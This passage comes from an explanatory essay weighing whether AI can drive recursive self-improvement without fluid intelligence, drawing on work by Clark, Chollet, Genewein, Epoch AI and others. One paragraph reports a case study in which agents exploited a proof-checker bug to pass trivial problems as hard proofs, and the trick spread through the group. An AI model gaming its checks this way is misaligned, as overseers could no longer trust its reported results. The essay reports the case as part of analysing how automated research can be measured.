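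The essay also answers the demand for a general learner. It argues that coordinating tools is itself a task that AI can take on, so "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", and the system as a whole can be general although none of its parts is. This is plausible for a pipeline in which one tool checks the data, another chooses the model and another tunes it. It is less clear what happens when a problem fits none of the tools. In the process the essay describes, people still notice this and decide what to do, and their insight is part of what makes the whole system general. Theano shows that narrow tools can greatly speed up researchers who have fluid intelligence, but not that the tools could continue the research without them.

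### How much of the work is routine

Clark supports his view with Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. He used the remark again in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a longer version of the argument, which he and his colleague Marina Favaro published in June 2026. They consider a case in which Claude never acquires good research taste and people spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets directions. Each person would then steer far more work than before, which they think is enough for "compounding acceleration".

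The size of this fraction limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did all the routine work instantly and the rest continued at human speed, research would go 100 times faster if the rest was 1 per cent of the original work, 20 times faster if it was 5 per cent, and only five times faster if it was 20 per cent. Ball, purely for illustration, imagines a laboratory where 800 of 1,000 technical staff search for gains within the current paradigm and 200 look for new ones. Edison's figure comes from a proverb and Ball's from a thought experiment, so neither is evidence of what the fraction is in a real laboratory.

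Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as staff merged more code, and the company now has more project ideas than it can pursue. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind warns in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that when 95 per cent of a process is automated, the remaining 5 per cent can limit its speed, whether that part is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. A company might reorganise the work to avoid the bottleneck. Krier's example is the Indian pharmaceutical industry, which got around Western research costs in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs. But that took years of trial and navigating regulations.

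The share of hours spent on a task can also be a misleading measure of its importance, because a few hours of deciding what to do may determine whether the other thousand are useful. Cheap labour partly makes up for poor decisions, since a laboratory that can try ten directions has less need to pick the right one. But a company cannot try ten directions with its largest training runs.

Favaro and Clark also suggest that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude at which the researcher had gone off course, and asked models to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the proposal of Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. For its best model in November 2025,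 the figure was 51 per cent. The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise suggests that newer models would give better advice to a researcher who is stuck, but it doesn't show that they could set the direction themselves.

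### Running the whole process

Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied to Clark in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* He puts the chance of self-improvement without people by 2028 at under 10 per cent, though he thinks it possible by 2036. He accepts that AI is already speeding up AI researchers. But he objects that Clark goes from claiming AI can automate many parts of the work to claiming it can run all of it, when the evidence supports only the first claim.

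Rao says the whole process requires, among other things, choosing data mixtures, allocating scarce chips, designing trustworthy tests and interpreting ambiguous results. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge and institutional memory. He cites CL-bench, a test of how well models learn from fragmented real-life context, on which current models do poorly. Inefficient learning is therefore a problem here too, because an agent that needs a laboratory's unwritten knowledge has to learn it from a few scattered examples.

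Small errors can also build up over a long process. If an agent makes 100 decisions and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it gets all 100 right in only about 37 per cent of attempts. Laboratories have reviewers to catch such mistakes, and agents could review each other, but any reviewer who relies on the measured score would struggle to notice a mistake that improves it.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a more sympathetic response, gives less weight to the poor results on hard benchmarks that Rao cites, because models have repeatedly failed a new benchmark and then nearly saturated it within months. Its author had an agent work overnight on software that extracts a heartbeat from a phone camera's view of a fingertip, and the result was better than months of hand-coding. The author calls this an automated machine-learning engineer, and distinguishes it from an automated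 AI engineer, which would have to improve a frontier model instead of a small one. But the essay also makes the strong point, in Clark's favour, that the self-improvement loop requires only that AI research be automated, so a specialist that was "useless at everything else" could be enough. Nobody knows how long such a specialist would have to search for important ideas, because the number of possibilities is unknown.

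### Slower than what

When Clark says that uncreative systems would advance more slowly, he means more slowly than inventive systems, not than today. He told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that AI progress "is going to speed up in coming years".

Ball's figures suggest how large the effect could be. He reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-led research makes a laboratory's use of computing power about four times as efficient each year. Ball then imagines cases of what automated researchers might add. If the gains multiply from year to year, one can convert each case into months of progress at the human-led pace.

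| Ball's case | Efficiency gain in a year | Months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| People lead the research | 4 times | 12 |
| Automation adds a fifth | 4.8 times | 14 |
| Automation doubles the gain | 8 times | 18 |
| Ten times the researchers bring ten times the gain | 40 times | 32 |

Ball thinks the last case is unlikely, since human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. Even in that case, a year would bring less than three years of ordinary progress, but after three such years the laboratory's efficiency would have grown by a factor of 64,000 instead of 64. The middle cases, like the faster car, would be easy for the public to miss.

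All four cases assume a constant pace. An intelligence explosion would need the pace to keep rising, and Rao doubts that it could rise freely, because each new frontier model can't be built until enough chips, memory, electricity and data centres are available. Krier is also cautious about explosive scenarios. He thinks present systems are especially good at exploiting existing paradigms, particularly where feedback is plentiful, and that this "can still produce extremely fast progress". He is less sure that they can generate new paradigms.

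In Ball's imaginary laboratory, the 200 people looking for new paradigms also get automated assistants. They can then test unusual ideas much faster, even if the assistants never come up with such ideas themselves. Ball thinks the benefit depends on how good the people's ideas are and how many can be tested without new data from the physical world, but he doubts it would be negligible.

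## The view that skilled systems could build the general learner

A middle position between Chollet's and Clark's is that a laboratory doesn't need to start with a general learner, because systems with great research skill might eventually help people discover one by assisting their search for new paradigms. People who hold this position can agree with Chollet that the fastest growth needs fluid intelligence, and with Clark that AI research can speed up a good deal without it.

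The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that researchers will find a new architecture with AI's help. Altman expects it to be as large a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks that came before them. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, takes the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. But Altman can believe both that the next big gain needs a new idea and that present systems can help find it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that if today's neural networks prove insufficient for human-level AI, weaker systems may still speed up the search for a replacement.

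### Two loops

Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, explains how skill might turn into better thinking. He measures fluid intelligence by how much a system gains from using its full capacity for thought, and he describes two feedback loops. The knowledge production loop goes like this:

1. A system thinks through problems or tries things out, and so generates new results.
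2. The system or its developers store the results.
3. The developers train the system, or its successor, on what they have stored.
4. The improved system generates better results, and the cycle starts again.

The loop needs a continuous supply of computing power.

In the fluid intelligence enhancement loop, research improves thinking algorithms, the procedures that determine how a system uses computing power on a problem. Suppose a system needs 1,000 experiments for each useful finding and can run 10,000 a year, so it makes ten findings a year. An algorithm that halves the experiments needed per finding raises this to 20 on the same chips, and four such halvings raise it to 160. More knowledge also reduces the experiments needed, but mainly on subjects the system already knows something about. A better algorithm can also help with unfamiliar subjects, including the search for the next algorithm.

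Cotton-Barratt expects the two loops to work together. A system might add knowledge for many rounds before it finds a fundamental upgrade to its thinking, so even the enhancement loop would consist largely of producing knowledge. He thinks such upgrades could make recursive improvement more explosive.

He also considers it "quite plausible" that the knowledge loop alone could lead to transformative AI, without strongly superhuman fluid intelligence. But he pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" working things out at scale, and geniuses have plenty of fluid intelligence. So his claim that AI need not think far better than people doesn't imply that stored skill is enough by itself.

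Genewein and colleagues make a similar division by analogy with human history. They call changes to an AI system's code, design and hardware "genetic" self-improvement, and the accumulation of reusable tools, papers and proofs "memetic" self-improvement. Recent human progress has come much more from culture than from genes, because genes change slowly. AI developers can alter a system's design quickly, so "genetic" improvement might matter more for machines. Their "genetic" category is broader than Cotton-Barratt's enhancement loop because it includes changes that only make a system cheaper to run.

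### AlphaGo, stage by stage

Cotton-Barratt's main example of the knowledge loop is AlphaGo.

**Human games.** Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that researchers first gave the program 100,000 games by top amateurs and taught it to imitate them.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two kinds of network in the program AlphaGo. A policy network selects promising moves, and a value network estimates how good a position is. Together they store the program's skill.

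AlphaGo chooses a move by tree search, which explores possible continuations. A Go board has 361 points, so the first four moves alone allow about 17 billion sequences. If the policy network narrows each choice to five moves, 625 sequences remain. The value network reduces the search further by judging positions before the game ends.

**Self-play.** The program plays against itself. This creates new games, each with a known winner, and some contain positions that no person has played.

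Retraining on the new games improves the networks, and better networks guide the search better. This cycle is especially direct in AlphaZero, a later version. Its search finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen without searching, and developers train the network to propose such moves right away. The results of the search thus become stored skill, which improves later searches.

The human games turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and according to Google DeepMind (2017), after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The company attributed its power and efficiency more to a change in the algorithm than to better hardware. The system ran the knowledge loop by itself, but its developers devised the new algorithm, which is a step in the enhancement loop.

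The knowledge loop may improve a system's skill without improving its efficiency at acquiring new skills, which Chollet defines as intelligence. AlphaZero became far better at Go, but it had to train from scratch to learn chess, with the same learning algorithm.

Go suited the loop for three reasons. The rules determine the winner, so feedback is clear even though individual positions are hard to judge. The search space is enormous but bounded, because every move comes from a short list and the rules never change. A program can also play a game with very little time and computation. In AI research, by contrast, nobody can list every possible next experiment, and a result may be ambiguous even after weeks of training.

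### How far language models complete the loop

In March 2025, Cotton-Barratt thought language models were on the borderline of completing the knowledge loop. Parts of it were already in use. People or the model itself ranked the model's answers to teach it how to behave, and developers trained models on the best examples of the models' own reasoning. But he thought models could not yet produce new knowledge that was very helpful by the standards of human civilization, because they lacked clear feedback and the search space was broad. He expected the loop to improve performance only up to a point for the time being.

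His assessment now looks out of date for fields in which a program can check the results. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaGo's approach to mathematics written in a formal language, in which software can verify every step of a proof. This checking provides feedback as clear as a board game's, though the number of possible proofs is unlimited. Among later results, Genewein and colleagues list a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. These algorithms directly benefit AI, since training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices.

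The loop has also become a larger part of how developers build models. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial practice tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use more computing power than pretraining.

The loop is less complete in AI research itself. In a blog post quoted by Fortune, OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures effort, and OpenAI says the agents do well-defined tasks under human direction. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) adds that agents make their products, such as the training of a model, more efficient, while the research process that creates those products gets no more efficient. Some systems now work on the process too, with promising results in coding, but the paper considers it unclear whether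 this can make frontier AI research more efficient. So there is good evidence that machines can drive the knowledge loop in some fields, and much less evidence that they can drive the enhancement loop.

### The bootstrapping argument

The middle position depends on a bootstrapping argument, which one can state as three premises:

1. Many small steps lead to a much better learning algorithm, and a skilled system that learns inefficiently can take them.
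2. Such a system can recognise a better algorithm when it finds one.
3. The laboratory as a whole learns through repeated training runs, which makes up for weak learning in each model.

If all three are true, a laboratory can start with systems that have only research skill and use them to build a general learner later. This is easier if people stay involved, because they can take a step or notice a result that the systems miss. Altman's bet requires only this easier version, but an intelligence explosion without people requires the systems to do all the work themselves.

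### Can small steps reach a better learning algorithm?

Natural selection is an obvious precedent. It produced human learning through small inherited changes, without any understanding of brains, but it took hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of animals.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind provide a faster example. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes in response to its successes and failures. Experts normally write such rules as equations, after much trial and error. Oh and colleagues instead used a neural network with random initial settings as the rule, so at first it changed agents at random. A large population of agents then used the rule, each in its own environment. A second learning process repeatedly used their results to calculate which small adjustment to the rule would have helped them, and made it. The resulting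 rule, called DiscoRL, outperformed many existing algorithms.

A version of the learning rule found on 57 Atari games also worked on two sets of games that the process hadn't used. A second version, found on 103 games, worked in further unfamiliar environments. In *AI that develops its own algorithms*, a commentary on the study, Lehman (2025) notes that the rule's performance rose with the number of distinct training environments. A laboratory could therefore hope to get a better learning rule by using more games and more computing power.

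However, people built most of what made the small steps possible. They designed the search and chose the games, each of which came with a score. *GREMLIN* (2026) tried to remove some of this help by replacing the human-designed games with sixteen environments generated from random neural networks. DQN, an older standard algorithm, beat the resulting rule on most games, both generated and human-designed. The experiment used far fewer environments than the 103-game version of DiscoRL, and the researchers don't know whether longer training would make their rule competitive. Still, the result suggests that good practice environments are hard to produce automatically.

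Some steps towards a general learner may also bring no improvement on their own. Suppose a new design needs three changes, and there are 100 options for each. If each correct change helps a little, a system can find them one at a time, in at most 300 tests. If they help only in combination, it may need a million tests, because no correct change brings any improvement without the other two. DiscoRL's search had an easier task, since it could adjust a neural network's settings by tiny amounts and find which direction was better.

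It is hard to tell which case applies to the abilities that present models lack. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts, which would involve completely new architectures or training procedures and which they consider nearly impossible to predict. They count continual learning and much longer working memory as evolutions, and many researchers already work on both. If a general learner needs only the evolutions, the premise seems fairly likely to hold.

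Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is optimistic for a related reason. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, because meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to more computing power. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't check those results, and his company has a commercial interest in the forecast, although he uses it to argue for slowdowns. On his account, computing power would also limit self-improvement, since a clever system without bigger computers might have fewer algorithms to discover.

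A stronger objection comes from a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Under this hypothesis, a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If a better learning algorithm depends on a concept that nobody has yet, such a system might make thousands of small improvements without ever finding it.

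DiscoRL is a partial answer. Oh and colleagues let their agents make predictions whose meaning no person had specified, and found that these predictions signalled useful things such as large rewards coming soon. So an automated search can find useful quantities that nobody defined in advance. But a useful signal in a game is very different from a concept like gravity.

### Could an inefficient learner recognise a better one?

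Comparing learners is usually easier than being a good one. Chollet's definition suggests comparing them with equal prior knowledge and equal practice, and a program could do that without fluid intelligence. In the DiscoRL process, scores were enough to find a better update rule, though nothing in the process understood why it was better.

A noisy test may not be a serious problem either. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 candidate algorithms, only one of which is better, and the test wrongly passes one in every thousand of the others. About eleven candidates pass, and the laboratory can examine those more carefully.

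The problem is harder if the test has a systematic flaw, because repeating it will favour the same wrong candidates. A common worry is that a method that wins on small models may lose on large ones, or the reverse. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL still worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than were used to discover it, which is encouraging. But a laboratory can't afford to run eleven candidates at the scale of its largest model, and Pachocki says that large training runs still sometimes surprise OpenAI.

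A strong search also tends to find flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents recognised the cheating, warned the others and tried to alert the organizers, but they had no power to stop it. So models can sometimes spot a false success that the automatic score accepts. But these agents knew what a proof was supposed to be, which made the cheating easier to recognise than a flaw in an unfamiliar algorithm would be.

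A single score also can't easily capture what the laboratory wants from a general learner. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A search for better learning might therefore produce a system that learns tasks like those in the test very quickly but learns other tasks no faster than before. Genewein and colleagues suggest using open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, instead of fixed tests. These goals are harder to satisfy by accident, but their feedback is sparse and slow, so the search would be much slower.

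An algorithm may also look bad when a system first finds it. Researchers have spent years adjusting their software, data and chips to transformers, so a rival without these adjustments may score lower even if it has more potential. A system that keeps only the winner of each comparison would discard the rival. To keep it, the system would need some reason to expect it to improve, which is again a matter of research taste.

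### Learning by the whole laboratory

The third premise is about the organization that trains the model. A model with fixed weights may forget what it learned on a project, but the laboratory can keep the records and train the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues describe each generation's outputs as material that developers can distil into the next one. Models can also use the stored tools, notes and papers without retraining.

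Human history gives this premise its best support. People today can learn calculus because others worked it out and wrote it down, not because their brains are much better than those of people 10,000 years ago. In the thought experiment about pre-Newtonian science, no single scholar of 1600 could have reached general relativity, but successive generations of scientists got there in about three centuries by building on earlier work. If a population can become vastly more capable while each member's ability to learn stays about the same, perhaps a series of AI models can too.

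But each scientist in that chain was an efficient learner by Chollet's standard. Newton and Einstein formed new concepts from modest evidence, and other people needed only a few books and lessons to understand those concepts. A chain of weaker learners might pass on knowledge without adding much to it.

The laboratory must also select which outputs it trains the next model on. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model's performance stalls or even degrades when it is repeatedly trained on its own unselected output. Extra search or checking can improve the output before retraining, as AlphaZero's search did. The third premise depends on the second, because a laboratory that cannot tell good findings from bad ones will teach both to its next model.

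Suppose it selects well, and 1,000 agents each run ten experiments a day. In three months they would produce 900,000 records, far more than the laboratory's staff could. Most would probably concern small changes to known recipes, so they would mainly make the next model better at tuning recipes. The model would need records of searches for learning algorithms, including some that succeeded, to get better at finding new ones. The knowledge loop can therefore feed the enhancement loop, but only after a person or system has begun that search.

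The speed of the process depends on how long each cycle takes. If the laboratory releases a new model every three months and a fundamental upgrade takes 40 generations of accumulated knowledge, the upgrade arrives after ten years. It would come sooner if automated research shortened each cycle, or if a human researcher at the laboratory found it first.

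## Whether AI advances through rare ideas or many small improvements

Chollet and Clark disagree about AI's past as well as its future. If Chollet is right, AI should have advanced in a few jumps, each set off by a new idea, with shrinking gains in between. Clark thinks researchers mostly scale up a working system and fix what breaks, which implies that large gains should also have built up in years without a major idea. Several groups have tried to measure where the gains came from.

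### How fast the recipes improve

A new language model can beat the previous one for four reasons. Its developers may have used more computing power, or collected or filtered the training text more carefully. They may have found a better algorithm, such as a network design that learns more from the same text. Or they may have added more training after pretraining, for example by rewarding the model for correct answers.

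Researchers compare these sources by converting the last three into equivalent amounts of computing power. If an old recipe needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain test score and a new recipe needs 25, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. People usually call the growth of this number algorithmic progress, although it includes the effect of better data.

A detailed recent estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The team first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then described a model's capability C as

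C = k log F + b,

where F is the computation used to train the model, k is how strongly capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

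The figure is very uncertain, mostly because of k. If extra computation helps a model only a little, better recipes must explain more of the improvement. Across the three families of Meta models, the estimates ran from 1 to 50 times a year. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the same scale. Better recipes would have added about 0.3 of those units with no extra computation, so recipes and computing power seem to have mattered about equally.

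Ho estimated in a 2024 study that pretraining becomes 3 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two networks don't look very different. The essay's two possible explanations for such fast gains are better data and a few algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

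### One large jump and many small tweaks

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether AI advances through many small improvements. They took a small modern transformer and swapped its newer components for older ones to see how much more computation it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

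The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network, at a range of small sizes. The LSTMs needed 8 to 29 times as much computation for the same result, and the gap grew with scale. The team extrapolated a gap of about 77 times for a typical large model of 2017. For 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since LSTMs, which breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
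|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72 per cent |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16 per cent |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12 per cent |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The second row refers to a 2022 correction by researchers at DeepMind. An influential 2020 study had advised developers to spend most of their extra computation on larger models, and the researchers showed that the amount of data should grow in the same proportion as model size. The correction took careful measurement more than a new concept.

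One architectural change outweighs everything else in the table, which seems to favour Chollet, and Gundlach and colleagues themselves describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare transitions. But much of the gain from that change depended on scaling, which is the work Clark describes. The gain was 8 to 29 times in a small model and 352 times in a large one.

For the same reason, a laboratory that has stopped making discoveries could still report rapid algorithmic progress if it kept buying chips to train larger models. For example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size stays constant at about a factor of 2.

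The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its largest networks had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that an earlier version extended the results by five orders of magnitude. The study also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data.

### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they improved efficiency about 1.57 times a year, or roughly 15 times over six years, well short of the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

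This doesn't contradict the finding about transformers, because the 2019 recipe was already a transformer. Patel and Han measured a period between jumps, when progress continued, mostly because of data. Their results may not carry over to the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text, or to harder questions, since the study tested only fairly easy ones. They stress that much work on model design aimed to make larger training runs possible, and their measure does not count that benefit.

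Other evidence points the same way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs with equal computing budgets in which training on three different collections of text led to average scores of 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. That spread of about 7 points was larger than the gain from the new network component the paper was testing. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that recent models such as Qwen3 were trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, while the older Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 probably contains more information from obscure sources such as old forum posts, but no benchmark measures that.

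The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it introduced no new algorithms for training after pretraining. It put its effort into automatic pipelines that generate tasks with checkable answers, and it attributes essentially all the gains to the number, variety and checkability of these tasks.

Data work suits automation because a program can train small models on two versions of a dataset and compare their scores. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many past improvements this way. But filtering uses up a finite stock of data, since most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web crawl. They consider it an open question whether artificial data can replace that stock.

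### The transformer

An LSTM reads text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a similar network, which let it look back at every word of the original sentence while translating. In 2016 a team at Google built a small sentence-comparison model that used attention without reading word by word. The shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train came from image recognition.

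Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, put these parts together in 2017. They ran several attention operations side by side, gave the network a signal for each word's position, and removed the word-by-word reading that most translation systems relied on. The network could then process a whole sentence in parallel, which made much better use of the chips. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best existing translation systems.

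Earlier papers had already described almost every part. Translation also had a standard automatic score, so a system that tried this combination would have detected that it worked. But the system would have needed a reason to remove a component that worked well. It also could not have directly measured how valuable the change would become, because most of the advantage appeared only in much larger models.

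### Mixture-of-experts models

The history of the mixture-of-experts model looks more like engineering, although Clark names it with the transformer as a rare idea that transformed the field. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described the basic design in 1991, in which a gate assigns each input to one of several small networks, called experts. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and other researchers at Google built a version with thousands of experts that used only a few for each word, so it could hold far more knowledge without much more computation per word.

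Making mixture-of-experts models work took several fixes. The gate tends to favour experts that do well early, which then get more training and receive still more inputs. Shazeer's team added random noise to the gate's choices and a penalty for using the experts unevenly. Later teams put the experts into transformers and spread them across many chips.

Gundlach and colleagues use a published estimate of the method's gain, about 2 times, which is far below the transformer's. This figure may understate the method's importance, since Patel and Han list the method among the changes that mainly made more computing power usable. A skilled system could plausibly have done most of this work, because the central idea had been available for 26 years and the remaining problems showed up as measurable failures. So one of Clark's two examples of a rare idea supports his view that most of the work is engineering.

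### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, and companies were already using it to make chatbots more helpful. In 2022, researchers at Google had shown that large models answer better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. That year, another group had let a model attempt problems, kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, and trained the model on it.

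OpenAI did not publish its full method, but DeepSeek described a simple one in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers in the right format, without showing it examples of human reasoning. The model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. The method worked surprisingly well on a large model.

Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining computation. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the break in the trend came around April 2024, months before o1, and their method reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. There may have been a jump, but these results are not enough to establish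 it.

The parts were public and a program could grade the answers, so this is the most favourable of the three cases for a system that recombines known techniques. But the recipe needed scale. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Someone had to judge when models had become good enough and commit a great deal of computing power to an approach that might have failed.

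### Research taste

In hindsight, an advance always seems to combine only a few techniques, but no laboratory can test every combination of the techniques it knows. Research taste is the ability to pick the few combinations worth testing.

Judgement about which ideas to test matters most when computing power is scarce. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate ideas, of which five work, and enough chips to test 20. If it chooses at random, it will find one working idea on average. If a researcher's judgement puts four of the five among the 20, the laboratory finds four, and a random search would need four times as many chips to find as many. Adding agents that propose more ideas doesn't help if nobody can tell which ones to test.

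Researchers can save compute by testing ideas on small models first, but small tests mislead in both directions. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that advances that depend on large amounts of compute, which tended to be the most valuable, did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

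Small experiments still produce many innovations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that developers could have made half of them on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. But this count does not weight innovations by value, and the compute used to develop the more demanding ones doubles every year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider it unclear whether experiments must keep growing along with the largest models. If they must, laboratories will still be able to test only a small number of ideas, and choosing them well will become more important.

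Some evidence suggests that AI systems have taste of this sort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. This suggests that part of taste is a stored skill that a system can learn from the outcomes of past research. But people had already thought of both ideas, and a laboratory that wants an advance as important as the transformer has to recognise a very unusual idea.

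A doctoral student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expects rare ideas to be the hard part of automating AI research. The student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two other interviewees said that AI systems can easily generate ideas, and that the bottleneck is telling the good ones from the bad.

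### Where researchers' time goes

AI researchers report spending little of their time on ideas. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight of them for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). According to Epoch AI's summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, all eight said engineering and debugging were important and could be very time-consuming. This work remained a core part of the job even for senior people. Six emphasised planning and forming hypotheses, which seemed quick by comparison. Owen could not quantify this from the interviews, because people also form hypotheses while reading papers and designing experiments.

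A forum comment, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, lists some of the tasks that take up these hours, such as checking code for bugs, spotting odd entries in data and monitoring experiments for problems. Its author thinks these tasks are easier to automate than the whole research process, because laboratories can generate many graded examples of them or record how their staff do them.

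Field and colleagues spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas, or having taste, from carrying ideas out, and they often expected ideas and taste to be harder to automate. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often thought conceptual breakthroughs would be needed. The companies' staff have seen more of the recent progress, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in it. The sample is small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

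These interviews and the record of progress measure different things. Suppose 1,000 people work on language models for six years, and ten of them spend one year on the transformer. Those ten person-years are under 0.2 per cent of the labour, but on Gundlach and colleagues' figures they account for 72 per cent of the gains in efficiency. An AI system that could do all the other work would take over more than 99 per cent of the hours, though it might never have produced the most important result. However, the ten people's work would have had much less effect if the other 990 had not built larger models. The speed-up from automating only part of the labour depends on how the different kinds of work combine, which neither percentage measures.

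The record also omits the ideas that failed, so it doesn't show how many there were or how much judgement it took to avoid them. Nor does it show whether another group would have built the transformer a year later, though earlier work on attention makes that plausible. The sources of some gains are also secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes recent reductions in the model size needed for a given score about equally to progress that all companies share and to factors specific to each company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company-specific factors are ideas or thousands of small fixes.

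Measures of efficiency also capture refinements better than new ideas. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. They warned that this figure may greatly underestimate progress, because it covers only the period after the result was first achieved. Matching AlexNet with earlier methods might have taken an astronomical amount of computation, and the factor of 44 leaves out the ideas that made it possible.

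## What AI agents achieve when results can be scored automatically

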